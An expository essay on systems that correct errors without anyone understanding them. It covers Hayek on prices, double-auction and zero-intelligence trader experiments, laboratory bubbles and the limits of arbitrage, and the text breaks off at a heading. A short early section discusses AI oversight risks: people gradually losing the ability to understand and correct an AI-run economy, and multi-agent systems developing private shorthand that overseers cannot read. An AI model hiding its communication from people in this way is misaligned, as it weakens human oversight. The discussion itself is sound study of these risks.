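# Markets and other systems that correct themselves without anyone understanding them

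## What it means to correct errors without understanding

A self-correcting system moves back towards some state after an error without anyone directing it. Economists, biologists and legal scholars have described several: the price system, the evolution of species, the law that judges build up case by case, and ecosystems such as forests and lakes. People depend on all of them, and by most accounts nobody understands any of them as a whole.

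Feeding a large city is an everyday example. In the 1840s the French economist Frédéric Bastiat, in *There Are No Absolute Principles*, described a visit to Paris. A million people lived there, and all of them would have died within days if supplies had stopped. Eighty of France's departments, its administrative districts, had worked that day to supply the city "without co-operative planning or mutual arrangements", while the Parisians slept peacefully. Bastiat credited free exchange and the self-interest of everyone who took part. A farmer who sold wheat for the Paris trade would have known the local market price and perhaps the name of a dealer, and the dealer would have known a few millers. Nobody needed to know much more than that for the trade to work.

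A pattern that results from many people's actions but that nobody designed is called spontaneous order. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson described society in this way in 1767, and the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek became the idea's best-known modern proponent. Standard examples are languages, money and the common law, the body of rules that judges in England, the United States and elsewhere have made by deciding cases. The term does not cover evolution, because selection drives it rather than people's actions. Some variants survive or reproduce more than others, and the population changes as a result.

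Order that results from many people's actions without anyone designing it does not necessarily correct errors. A traffic jam arises this way, and it can last for hours.

### The parts of a correction

Suppose a miller who supplies a Paris baker fails to deliver one morning. The error is the gap between the flour in the storeroom and the flour needed for the day's bread. The signal is whatever alerts someone who can act on the gap, such as an empty shelf or a dealer's higher price. The response is what that person then does, perhaps buying from another mill. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives a similar example, in which goods keep flowing through "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver". The target is the state the responses push towards, here enough flour to bake the bread that customers will pay for.

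A system can have all of these parts and still make its errors worse. If today's error is *e*, and each day's response changes the supply by *k* times the error in the direction that reduces it, tomorrow's error is (1 − *k*)*e*. If *k* is 0.5, the error halves every day. If *k* is 1.5, the response overshoots, so a shortage of 10 sacks becomes a surplus of 5, then a shortage of 2.5, and the swings die away. If *k* is 2.5, the same shortage becomes a surplus of 15, then a shortage of 22.5, and the error grows without limit even though everyone responds to an accurate signal in the right direction. Late signals can have the same effect, because people go on responding to a shortage that has already ended.

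A process corrects errors relative to a target, which may or may not be what people want. A thermostat set to 10 degrees can work perfectly and leave the house too cold for the people in it. Bastiat conceded that there was misery, and perhaps starvation, in the city whose supply was so regular. *A market is a neural network*, an essay comparing markets with machine-learning systems, argues that markets maximise whatever people demand, meaning what they are willing to pay for. On that account, a family without money registers no demand, so its hunger is not an error that the market will correct. Natural selection likewise favours variants that leave more descendants, whether or not their bearers live well. Economists have proposed that the common law's target is the efficient rule, which minimises the total cost of harms, precautions and disputes, but a losing party may care more about fairness.

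A complaint about a self-correcting system can mean that the system failed to return to its target, or that it returned to a target the person complaining never wanted. Evidence of fast, reliable correction addresses only the first complaint.

### Legibility

Legibility is how well the people who govern a system or live under it can read and follow it. This sense of the word comes from the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which applies it mainly to governments. Scott wrote that the premodern state was "partially blind" because its officials knew little about their subjects' wealth, harvests, landholdings or even identities. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers made the population easier to tax, conscript and keep from rebelling. Scott compared the change to the modern beehive, whose removable frames let a beekeeper inspect the bees and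 take honey without destroying the colony.

A system can be legible to some people and opaque to others. In a later essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott gave the example of a small road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so people in each town know from the name where the road goes. But several nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher could not tell from the name which road was meant. The state's maps call it Route 77, a name that lets a stranger find the road but doesn't indicate where it goes.

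Scott held that any intervention in society requires a map of this kind, whether the purpose is to pay disability benefits or to watch political enemies. The map can also change what it measures. Under the Directory, the government of the late 1790s, France began to tax houses by the number of their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside. Peasants then built houses with as few openings as possible. The treasury could make up its losses by raising the rate per opening, so the tax corrected itself to meet a revenue target. By Scott's account, the damage to rural people's health lasted more than a century.

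Writers on AI have since taken up the word "legibility". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a statement by more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials. Its companion report on AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as produce text, lists legibility among its ten principles, separately from auditability. An agent is legible in this sense if its decisions reach people in terms they can follow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the danger of "legibility collapse". Agents that work together may develop compressed signals and private shorthand because these are efficient, but people find them harder to read. The paper leaves open whether every action has to stay legible, or whether tools that interpret the agents' traces would be enough.

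### The whole, the rules and the signal

That open question is easier to handle if we separate three kinds of understanding. The baker understands the rules. The contract obliges the miller to deliver a certain number of sacks on a certain day, the baker can claim compensation if they don't come, and a bakery that can't pay its debts will close. The baker also understands the signals. When flour gets more expensive, the baker uses less of it or charges more for bread, and when loaves are left unsold at closing time, the baker makes fewer the next day. But the baker doesn't understand how the whole system produces its results, and may not know why flour became more expensive, how thousands of other buyers are responding, or where the price will settle. Hayek's account of prices is largely about why this ignorance does so little harm.

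Knowing all of a system's rules is not the same as knowing the whole system. Scott illustrates this with the work-to-rule strike, in which employees follow the rulebook exactly and production nearly stops, because any workplace depends on habits and improvisations that no rulebook contains.

The economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, offers a more exact way to put the point, by defining understanding relative to a question. A question specifies a quantity to find, a set of interventions under which the answer must still hold, and a tolerance ε, the largest difference that does not matter. Let M be somebody's picture of the world and a(M, i) the answer that it yields under intervention i. Then M amounts to understanding, for that question, if

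‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε

for every intervention i in the set and every correct, more detailed picture M′. In words, more detail would change nothing that matters. One consequence is that people can refute a claim to understanding, by finding a detail that overturns the answer, but can never finally prove it.

By this standard the baker understands how many loaves to bake tomorrow. The baker probably does not understand what would happen to the city's bread if the government capped its price, because that depends on how farmers, millers and other bakers would react. A minister who wants to set such a cap has to answer this harder question. So how much understanding correction requires depends on who is doing the correcting and how they intervene.

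### The view under test

People can correct only systems they can understand. If AI comes to run much of the economy or the state in ways no one can understand, people will no longer be able to correct its errors.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a version of this view in *Gradual Disempowerment*, as part of a larger argument that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. They warn that an economy run by AI might become too complex for people to understand, and so to regulate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a shrinking group of people who are accountable for the work of machines but less and less able to check it, and warns of "ceding stewardship of a civilization we no longer understand".

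*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) claims that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the people they govern have roughly equal mental abilities. The philosopher John Rawls asked that citizens be able to follow the reasons their rulers give. Philip Pettit asked that they be able to contest interference, which requires recognising when it is arbitrary. Rost argues that an authority far more capable than its subjects would fail both tests, and that the usual safeguards would weaken together because they all depend on the same human capacity for oversight.

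Rost also discusses a possible solution from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz argues that people do not need to understand an authority's reasoning if they can judge its track record, as a patient might judge a doctor. Rost replies that this works only where people can assess the results independently, and that a large enough gap in ability between them and the authority also threatens their capacity to do so.

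### The counterargument

Against this view stands an argument from the systems with which this section began:

1. Markets, evolution, the common law and ecosystems correct their errors.
2. Nobody understands them as wholes.
3. So correction does not require understanding of the whole.
4. An economy run by AI could correct itself in the same way.
5. So the fact that such an economy would be incomprehensible is not in itself a reason for alarm.

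The forum post *We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists* makes a related argument. It claims that markets are already superintelligent because they produce far more than unorganised people could, and that people should judge the danger of AI in that light. *A market is a neural network* makes much the same comparison but reaches the opposite conclusion, that anyone who worries about AI taking over the world should also worry about markets, because they have already done so.

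The evidence on premise 1 is how these systems have performed. Economists can measure how far prices stray from fundamental value (what an asset is worth given the income it will pay) and how long prices take to return to it. Legal scholars can follow a rule through decades of decisions. Biologists have experiments on selection, and geologists have a long record of climate and extinction. In every case, the investigator has to name the target beforehand, because otherwise any outcome will count as a correction.

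Premise 2 is a claim about what people know. Hayek argued that the relevant knowledge of an economy is scattered among many people and never held by a single mind. Brunnermeier complicates the premise by arguing that a society understands more than any of its members does, because people trust experts and institutions such as auditors and central banks support that trust. Evidence about how much of the correcting these experts do therefore bears on the premise, even if none of them understands the whole.

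Premise 3 follows from Premises 1 and 2, and a single clear case would be enough to establish it. It leaves open whether correction requires participants to understand the rules or the signal. The relevant cases are those in which participants could not understand one or the other, such as when they held contracts they could not read or faced prices they could not interpret.

No economy run by AI has a long record to examine, so the evidence on premise 4 has to come from theory and from experiments with AI systems. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Balázs Szentes (2024) models an economy in which machines build new machines, and asks when market forces will contain the spread of a few "rogue" machines whose software has changed slightly. As a benchmark, Szentes shows that prices lead even badly misaligned machines to use resources efficiently, provided people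 can precisely understand and predict what every AI system will do. An incomprehensible economy would not meet that condition, so much depends on how the result changes as the condition weakens. Brunnermeier is also concerned that AI agents may learn how people think and respond while people cannot anticipate the agents, which could make prices harder to read.

Premise 5 depends on the target, meaning the state an economy corrects itself towards. An economy could correct itself quickly and reliably towards a state that serves its human members badly, as happened on a small scale under the window tax. The relevant evidence is about how far existing markets, courts and governments stay close to what people want because people buy, sue, vote, work and own things in them, and what happens to the target when people do less of this.

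## How prices coordinate people who do not know the reasons

Markets are the strongest evidence for the counterargument. Economists can explain how prices coordinate people who know very little, and they have tested that explanation with students in classrooms and with computer programs that choose at random.

### Hayek's two kinds of knowledge

Hayek wrote during a long dispute over central planning. Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist, had argued that nobody could run a complex economy rationally without market prices. Defenders of planning replied that a planner could calculate the right prices. Leonid Kantorovich developed a method for doing this, called linear programming, in the Soviet Union in 1939. The economist Samuel Bowles recalls in *Frederick Hayek's economy of knowledge* that he taught it to future planners in Havana in the late 1960s.

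Hayek objected that the planner would never have the data to put into the calculation. He distinguished scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A committee of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge available, but only the people nearby know that a machine is standing idle, a warehouse has a surplus, or a ship is about to leave half empty. Almost everyone has some knowledge of this kind that nobody else has, and much of it is soon out of date.

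Statistics can't give a planner this local knowledge. Officials compiling them have to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to decide.

The person on the spot still has to fit each decision to what everyone else is doing. Almost anything that happens in the world could affect the right choice, but Hayek argued that the person does not need to know about those events. A manufacturer only needs to know how much harder or easier one material has become to get compared with others.

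### A shortage of tin

In Hayek's example, a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of supply disappears. A few people know about this directly and shift resources in response. This leaves new gaps, which other people fill from other sources. The effect spreads to the substitutes for tin, the substitutes for those substitutes, and the things made from any of them. Most of the people who make these changes never learn what started them.

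Suppose that mines supply 100 tonnes of tin a month at $20 a kilogram, and that three users buy all of it: a cannery, a maker of solder for electronics, and a workshop that makes pewter tankards. Then a mine that produces 30 of those tonnes floods. At $20 the users still want 100 tonnes, but only 70 are for sale. Users who would otherwise go short offer more, and the price rises.

The cannery, the solder maker and the pewter workshop respond differently to a higher tin price because their alternatives differ. The cannery can pack some of its food in aluminium. The solder maker has no good substitute, and tin is a small part of the cost of a circuit board. Many of the workshop's customers will buy steel tankards if pewter gets more expensive.

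| User | Tonnes bought at $20 | Cut for each $1 rise | Tonnes bought at $26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannery | 50 | 2 | 38 |
| Solder maker | 30 | 0.5 | 27 |
| Pewter workshop | 20 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 5 | 70 |

Together the users cut their use by 5 tonnes for each dollar the price rises, so a $6 rise eliminates the 30-tonne shortage. If another mine could also produce an extra tonne for each dollar, the price would rise by only $5, because users would save 25 tonnes and the mine would supply the other 5.

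None of the three users needs to know about the flood. If the mine had stayed open and a battery company had started buying 30 tonnes a month whatever the price, tin would still have gone to $26, and the cannery, the solder maker and the workshop would have made the same cuts. Hayek thought it "very significant" that the cause makes no difference to what users should do.

An official who didn't know the users' alternatives might cut everyone's supply by 30 percent. The solder maker would lose 9 tonnes instead of 3, and the workshop 6 instead of 15. If we value each lost tonne at what its user would have paid for it, the equal cut costs the users about $744,000 a month and the price rise costs them $690,000. The official could do as well as the price by learning how each user's purchases change with the price. That would be easy with three users, but much harder with the tens of thousands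 Hayek had in mind.

Hayek compared the participants to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He thought their adjustments were imperfect and noted that the system works less well when prices are rigid. Bowles adds that a price gives people a reason to act as well as information. A cannery that ignores the shortage pays $26 a kilogram for tin it could have saved, so nobody has to order it to economise. But according to Bowles, this breaks down where contracts can't cover everything that matters. For example, an employer can't see exactly how hard an employee works, and a lender can't see how a borrower uses a loan.

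The reason for a price change sometimes matters. The cannery's managers can decide how much tin to buy this month from the price alone. But whether to spend millions on machinery for aluminium cans depends on how long the shortage will last, and a shortage caused by a flooded mine may end sooner than one caused by a battery company's demand for tin.

### Where the price comes from

Hayek doesn't explain how a market arrives at $26. The traditional textbook answer comes from the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. An imaginary auctioneer calls out a price, everyone states how much they would buy or sell at it, and the auctioneer tries other prices until the total people want to buy equals the total they want to sell. No one trades until then. Real markets rarely work this way.

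Many exchanges use something closer to a double auction. Any buyer can announce a bid at any time, and any seller can announce an asking price, or ask. A trade happens when someone accepts a bid or an ask, or when a new bid meets the lowest ask. Higher bids take priority over lower ones, and lower asks over higher ones.

Economists judge such a market partly by its allocative efficiency, which is the total gain from its trades divided by the largest total gain that any set of trades could have produced. If a buyer values something at $10 and it costs the seller $2, a trade between them creates a gain of $8, and the price only determines how they split it. Allocative efficiency doesn't measure whether the gains are shared fairly.

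In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), the economist Vernon Smith tested the double auction on students, mostly undergraduates. Each buyer received a card with the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller a card with the least they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. The students shouted bids and asks for five to ten minutes, and then the market reopened with the same cards for another "day". Smith could use the cards to calculate the equilibrium price, at which buyers would want as many units as sellers would offer.

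Prices moved towards that equilibrium in eight of the ten tests. In the first test the equilibrium was $2.00, and the average price went from $1.80 on the first day to $2.03 on the fifth. The standard deviation of individual prices around the equilibrium fell from 11.8 percent of the equilibrium price to 3.5 percent. In another test the average price was $5.29 on the first day, less than half the equilibrium of $10.75, and reached $10.90 by the fourth.

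In one of the two exceptions, every seller's card had the same minimum, $3.10, which was also the equilibrium price. The sellers all held out for more, and prices settled about 20 cents above that. Smith later repeated this design but paid the students their profits, plus five cents for each trade, and by the third day every trade was at $3.10. In the other, only sellers could quote prices, as in an ordinary shop. Buyers who had overpaid on the first day refused high offers afterwards, and prices stayed below equilibrium. When Smith let the buyers quote too, prices immediately moved towards equilibrium.

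Smith also issued new cards in some tests to see how the market would respond to a change in demand. When demand rose, a class of graduate economics students bid prices well above the new equilibrium, but prices fell back towards it on the second day. Smith attributed the convergence to learning, as traders saw which quotes succeeded and corrected their own.

### Shoppers who choose at random

In the same year the economist Gary Becker asked how much of economics depends on people choosing sensibly. By Peck (2004)'s account, Becker considered two kinds of irrational consumer, one who tries to repeat past purchases regardless of price and one who chooses at random. Random consumers spend their whole income on two goods but pick the split by chance. Peck (2006) gives the arithmetic. If a consumer with income *I* spends a random share α of it on a good with price *p*, the quantity bought is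 α*I*/*p*. Becker made every share between 0 and 1 equally likely, so the average share is one half and the average quantity is

*I* / (2*p*).

Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational", a line quoted in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro 2009). Consumers who each have $100 and spend a random share of it on a good buy an average of 5 units when the price is $10 and 2.5 units when it is $20. A single consumer may buy more at the higher price. Someone who happens to spend $20 on the good at the lower price and $80 at the higher one buys 2 units and then 4. But over thousands of consumers these accidents cancel out, and the market's demand falls as the price rises because people can no longer afford some of the quantities they used to buy.

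The economist Israel Kirzner replied that Becker had not got rid of rationality. As Langlois (2009) summarises the objection in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Becker's consumers take prices as given. For a market to reach equilibrium, somebody has to change the prices, and Kirzner thought that person had to do so on purpose.

### Traders with zero intelligence

Three decades later Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran an experiment in which random traders set the prices too. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) traces the experiment to a course he taught at Carnegie Mellon University after the 1987 stock market crash, which the press blamed on computer trading. Students in the course wrote trading programs, but first they traded with one another by keyboard, six as buyers and six as sellers. Instead of cards, each student had a private list of costs or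 values on screen. These lists put the equilibrium between $82 and $86, and prices quickly settled in the low eighties.

The students' programs did roughly the same, with more volatility. The students then wanted to compete against their teacher, so Gode and Sunder wrote their own program, with a strategy that took one line of code. A seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value, with every price in the range equally likely. The program had no memory, did not learn, and was not written to maximize profit. Twelve copies of it traded with each other.

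*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) compared two kinds of traders that quoted prices at random. One kind was under a budget constraint, meaning that it could not buy above its value or sell below its cost, and the other was not. With the constraint, prices moved closer to equilibrium during a trading period, though they fluctuated much more than in the human market. Efficiency was around 99 percent, virtually the same as with people. Without the constraint, Tubaro reports, prices swung wildly without converging, and efficiency was low. Gode and Sunder suspected a bug and spent months looking for one, but none of the many they found changed the result.

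Gode and Sunder concluded that the double auction's efficiency comes "largely from its structure, independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning". This goes further than Hayek, because his cannery responds to the price of tin, whereas a zero-intelligence trader ignores every price.

### Three buyers and three sellers

Suppose three buyers value one unit of a good at $10, $7 and $4, and three sellers can each supply one unit at costs of $2, $5 and $8. The total gain is largest when the $10 and $7 buyers buy from the $2 and $5 sellers, and the $4 buyer and the $8 seller don't trade. That gain is $17 − $7 = $10. Any single price between $5 and $7 would produce this outcome.

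Suppose first that everyone quotes at random between $0 and $12, without the constraint, until all six have traded. The total gain is (10 + 7 + 4) − (2 + 5 + 8) = $6 no matter who trades with whom, so efficiency is 60 percent.

If losses are banned but traders meet by chance instead of through an auction, the $10 buyer might buy from the $8 seller, the $7 buyer from the $5 seller, and the $4 buyer from the $2 seller. The total gain is again only $6. Other pairings do better. If every pair that can trade without loss is equally likely to meet, average efficiency is 78 percent.

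The final version keeps the constraint and adds the auction. All the remaining traders quote at once, and the highest bidder trades with the lowest asker if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Otherwise, everyone quotes again. Average efficiency rises to about 97 percent. The $4 buyer can never bid more than $4, so it trades only when any other remaining buyers happen to bid even less and a seller asks very little.

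The same market shows why prices tend towards equilibrium. Just over half the time, the $10 buyer and the $2 seller trade first, at a price anywhere from $2 to $10. After that, only the $7 buyer and the $5 seller can trade without a loss, and their price has to fall between $5 and $7.

Sunder reports how much each rule contributes to efficiency in a market where only one buyer and one seller ought to trade, however many others take part. If chance decides who gets the good, efficiency can fall almost to zero. If bids are binding and the highest has priority, efficiency averages at least 75 percent. Letting sellers quote as well raises that minimum to 81 percent. Average efficiency stays high because a buyer who values the good much less than the rightful buyer rarely outbids them, and little is lost when the winner values it almost as much.

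### What the critics found

The prices are the weakest part of the result. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat compared 150 simulated trading periods with periods from five sessions with people. The standard deviation of prices was typically 8.53 among the random traders and 1.70 among the people. Any narrowing of the random traders' prices during one period disappeared at the start of the next, because the traders remembered nothing. Gjerstad and Shachat ask whether anyone would say that a wheat market had converged if, every day, contracts sold for $624, then $371, then $736, and so on until a last sale near equilibrium. A manager deciding how much tin to save would learn little from such prices. The standard deviation fell to 1.74 with simulated traders that used past quotes to estimate which offers were likely to succeed and chose accordingly.

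Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that random traders' average prices can differ significantly from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetrical, and that the gap is predictable. Smith's test with identical sellers shows how this can happen. If every seller has a cost of $3.10, and that is also the equilibrium price, the rule against selling at a loss prevents any sale below $3.10. Random traders will make some sales above it, so their average must be too high. Smith's students reached $3.10 when he paid them, but random traders never would. Cliff and Bruten gave their own traders a simple form of machine learning, and these came significantly closer to human results.

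The efficiency result also depends on details of the auction. In Gode and Sunder's market, every trade cancelled all outstanding bids and asks, so everyone still in the market got to quote again. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, simulated a similar market of 200 traders 500 times. Average efficiency was 91 percent when each trade cleared the quotes, but 50 percent when quotes stayed on the books and each trader acted only once. Rules that cleared only some of the quotes worked about as well as clearing them all. People can see that a quote is bad and revise it, but traders that can't see this need a rule that makes them quote again.

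Market structure still explains much of these results. Random traders under well-chosen rules capture nearly all the available gains in many markets, and a little learning removes most of the error in prices. But most of these experiments hold supply and demand fixed while people or programs search for one equilibrium, and Smith's new cards changed them only once in a test. Hayek was writing about constant adjustment to change. After Hurricane Katrina closed nine American oil refineries in 2005, the prices of petroleum products were unstable for months. Gjerstad and Shachat write that economists have no theory of how prices settle after such a disruption.

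### What the budget constraint presupposes

The strongest criticism concerns the constraint, which Gode and Sunder described as discipline the market imposes on traders, who must be able to pay for what they buy. But nothing in the market stops a buyer with $1,000 who values a tankard at $10 from paying $900 for it and losing $890. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that to prevent this, the organisers would have to interrogate buyers about their values, search them, and confiscate any money above those values. They conclude that Gode and Sunder had built a minimum of rationality into the traders themselves, who refuse any trade that would leave them worse off. Tubaro agrees, and describes the traders as improving their position without maximising it.

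Tubaro also finds some rationality in the order of trading. Gode and Sunder's traders could each trade several units, but buyers had to start with the unit they valued most and sellers with the one that cost them least. A person who did this would be ranking their needs and acting on the ranking.

Sunder considers the condition so weak that it is almost the same as requiring traders to settle their accounts. But he also writes that the freedom to refuse an offer does not help buyers who don't know that they shouldn't pay more than a good is worth to them, so his model assumes traders with "the judgment to avoid losses". The random traders did not have to understand the market, its rules or its prices, because the software handled the rules and they ignored the prices. They did need the correct figure for their own cost or value, which the experimenters gave them.

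Outside the laboratory, people have to find that figure themselves. A baker can work out the cost of a loaf from the bills for flour, wages and rent. The cannery's managers can compare the cost of a tin can with that of an aluminium one. Someone who buys a share to resell it has no such figure, because what the share is worth to them depends on what other people will later pay for it.

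## When prices stay wrong

A buyer who plans to resell a share may knowingly pay more than its future income is worth, expecting the next buyer to pay even more. If enough people do this, they create a bubble, in which the price climbs far above fundamental value and later falls back. Bubbles are hard to prove outside the laboratory because nobody can observe fundamental value directly. In the 1980s Vernon Smith and two colleagues set up a laboratory market in which everybody could observe it.

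### Bubbles around a known value

Williams, Suchanek and Smith (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, had people trade a share that paid a dividend at the end of each of 15 or 30 periods. The dividends were random, but all the traders knew the probabilities. Porter and Smith (2003), in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, describe a version with 15 periods and an average dividend of 24 cents. The share was therefore worth 15 × $0.24 = $3.60 at the start, and 24 cents less after each dividend. The experimenters showed everyone the share's current value before every period. People traded by double auction and took home their dividends and trading profits in cash.

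In 14 of the 22 experiments the price rose well above this value and then crashed. First-time traders typically pushed it to two or three times the value.

Williams and colleagues found that the number of bids and offers helped to predict the next price:

P<sub>t</sub> − P<sub>t−1</sub> = α + β(B<sub>t−1</sub> − O<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here P<sub>t</sub> is the average price in period *t*, and B<sub>t−1</sub> and O<sub>t−1</sub> are the numbers of bids and offers in the previous period. If they are equal, the price should change by α, which the researchers expected to be minus 24 cents, the same as the fall in value. β is positive, so extra bids push the price up. If β were 2 cents, 20 more bids than offers would raise the price by 16 cents while the value fell by 24. The equation left much of the movement in prices unexplained, but it often predicted turning points, which the traders' own forecasts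 always missed.

Several obvious remedies did little. Bubbles were about as large when the experimenters fixed the dividend in advance, and when the traders were business people instead of students. Letting people buy with borrowed money made first-timers' bubbles larger. What helped most was repeating the market with the same group. These are Porter and Smith's averages for the basic design, where the size index measures how far prices swung relative to fundamental value:

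| Previous markets | Experiments | Size index | Length in periods | Times each share changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 1.21 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| One | 4 | 0.75 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Two | 3 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The last row is based on only three experiments, but later work supports the trend. FORRT's *Thar She Blows*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, summarises a preregistered 2024 replication that found substantially less mispricing when people took part in a market for the second time.

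The learning may not carry over to new conditions, though. Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008) concluded in *Thar She Blows* that experience prevents bubbles only while the environment stays much the same. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2021) used a different market design in *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles* and still saw sizable bubbles after three repetitions. Investors outside the laboratory rarely face the same market three times with the same people.

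Porter and Smith also report experiments in which three graduate students who had read the 1988 paper joined six or nine ordinary traders. The three could see the counts of bids and offers, and they could sell short, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later to return them. When the other traders had been through one market before, the informed students kept prices close to the shares' true value. When the others were first-timers, the informed students had by period 11 sold as much as they were allowed to, and the bubble continued. They then had to buy shares back to avoid a penalty, which stopped the price from falling to its true value at the end.

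### Why arbitrage needs money

The three students were attempting arbitrage, which is how financial markets are supposed to correct their own prices. Anyone who notices that an asset is too expensive can profit by selling it, and the selling pushes the price down. Textbook arbitrage takes no money and involves no risk, because the arbitrageur buys and sells the same thing at the same moment.

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows that arbitrage takes capital in practice. Suppose identical contracts on German government bonds trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt, and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges as security. If both prices move to 242,500, the profit is 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there immediately demands another 5,000 marks. An arbitrageur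 who can't raise the money has to close the position at a loss, even though the two prices are certain to meet eventually.

Most arbitrageurs are specialists who invest other people's money. Their clients don't know the strategy and couldn't easily judge it if they did, so they judge the results. A loss may mean that the manager is bad at the job or that a sound trade has temporarily gone the wrong way. Clients can't tell which, so it is reasonable for them to withdraw their money.

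### Shleifer and Vishny's model

The model has three periods and one unit of a divisible asset with fundamental value V. Arbitrageurs know V, but noise traders, who trade on mistaken beliefs, are too pessimistic. The noise traders spend S₁ less on the asset than V would justify in period 1, and S₂ less in period 2. In period 3 everyone learns V and the price returns to it.

Arbitrageurs have F₁ to invest in period 1 and put D₁ of it into the asset. In period 2, if the noise traders are still pessimistic, the arbitrageurs invest everything they have left, F₂. The prices are

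p₁ = V − S₁ + D₁

p₂ = V − S₂ + F₂

and the money left in period 2 is

F₂ = F₁ − aD₁(1 − p₂/p₁).

The term in brackets is the fraction by which the price has fallen. The number *a* measures how strongly clients react. If *a* is 1, the arbitrageurs lose only what the trade lost. If *a* is 2, clients withdraw another dollar for every dollar lost.

Suppose an asset's true value V is 100, the first shock of pessimism is 30, and arbitrageurs invest all of their 20. The price is 100 − 30 + 20 = 90. Then the shock deepens to 40. If *a* is 2, the price falls to 72. That is a 20 percent drop, so the arbitrageurs lose 4 on the trade and their investors withdraw another 4. The arbitrageurs have 12 left, and 100 − 40 + 12 = 72.

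| Clients' reaction | Arbitrage money left | Price in period 2 | Arbitrageurs' share of the asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all losses (*a* = 0) | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| Stay, but add nothing (*a* = 1) | 17.1 | 77.1 | 22% |
| Withdraw strongly (*a* = 2) | 12 | 72 | 17% |
| Withdraw more strongly still (*a* = 3) | 0 | 60 | 0% |

The arbitrageurs hold 22 percent of the asset in period 1. When *a* is 2, they sell a quarter of that holding in period 2, even though buying at 72 and waiting returns 39 percent, compared with 11 percent for buying at 90. Each extra dollar of pessimism now lowers the price by $1.80. When *a* is 3, the price is the same as if there were no arbitrageurs.

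Arbitrageurs who foresee this may hold money back at the start. In Shleifer and Vishny's own example, *a* is 1.2, and arbitrageurs invest everything only if the chance of a deeper shock is below 35 percent. If that chance is 50 percent, they keep some cash, and the first price is about 87 instead of 90 on the scale used here.

Milton Friedman argued that arbitrage could destabilise prices only if arbitrageurs lost money on average, which seemed implausible. In Shleifer and Vishny's "The Limits of Arbitrage", arbitrageurs make money on average and usually move prices towards value. But they lose money when prices are furthest from value, which is also when they do least to correct them. Nervous clients don't always make markets worse, though. If a price recovers in stages, the first gains attract new money, which can speed up the rest of the recovery.

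American bank shares in 1990 and 1991 fit the model. Shleifer and Vishny recount that many funds specialising in cheap shares bought them as prices fell, lost most of their clients' money when prices fell further, and had to sell. The shares later did very well, but many of the funds had closed by then.

Brav, Heaton and Li (2010) ran a broader test in *The limits of the limits of arbitrage*. They sorted shares by how much each one's price moves for reasons specific to the company. This risk should deter specialised arbitrageurs, so mispricing should be worst among the shares with the most of it. They found strong support for this among overpriced shares but none among underpriced ones, which are the kind the model describes.

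### Betting against a crowd

An arbitrageur with patient clients still has to worry about other traders. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) showed that noise traders' unpredictable beliefs create risk even if an asset's income is certain. Suppose two assets pay the same dividends, but one sells for $100 and the other for $95. An arbitrageur buys the cheaper one, sells the other short, and makes $5 if the gap closes. But if the arbitrageur has to close the trade next year, when the cheaper one has fallen to $85 and the other is still at $100, the loss is $10. This risk makes arbitrageurs bet cautiously, so part of the gap remains.

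In the same model the noise traders can earn higher average returns than the arbitrageurs, because they hold more of the asset that their own changes of mind have made risky. So losses won't necessarily drive them out of the market.

Arbitrageurs who know that an asset is overpriced can sometimes make more by holding it than by betting against it. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models a bubble that bursts only when enough arbitrageurs sell at about the same time. Each would like to sell just before that, but none knows when the others will sell. So they stay in, and the bubble can last long after they have all recognised it. A minor piece of news can end it if it gives them a common moment to sell.

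During the technology boom of the late 1990s, hedge funds behaved much like this. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Franzoni, 2026) reviews a study of the shareholdings they had to report to American regulators. Technology shares made up a larger proportion of their holdings than of the market as a whole, at least until prices peaked in March 2000. The reports did not cover short positions, but the study found no sign that these were growing. George Soros's fund bought technology shares aggressively and attracted new money. Tiger, a fund that refused to do so, had sold all of its technology shares by June 1999. Its returns lagged, its clients left, and it closed in March 2000, just as technology share prices began to collapse.

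### Palm and 3Com

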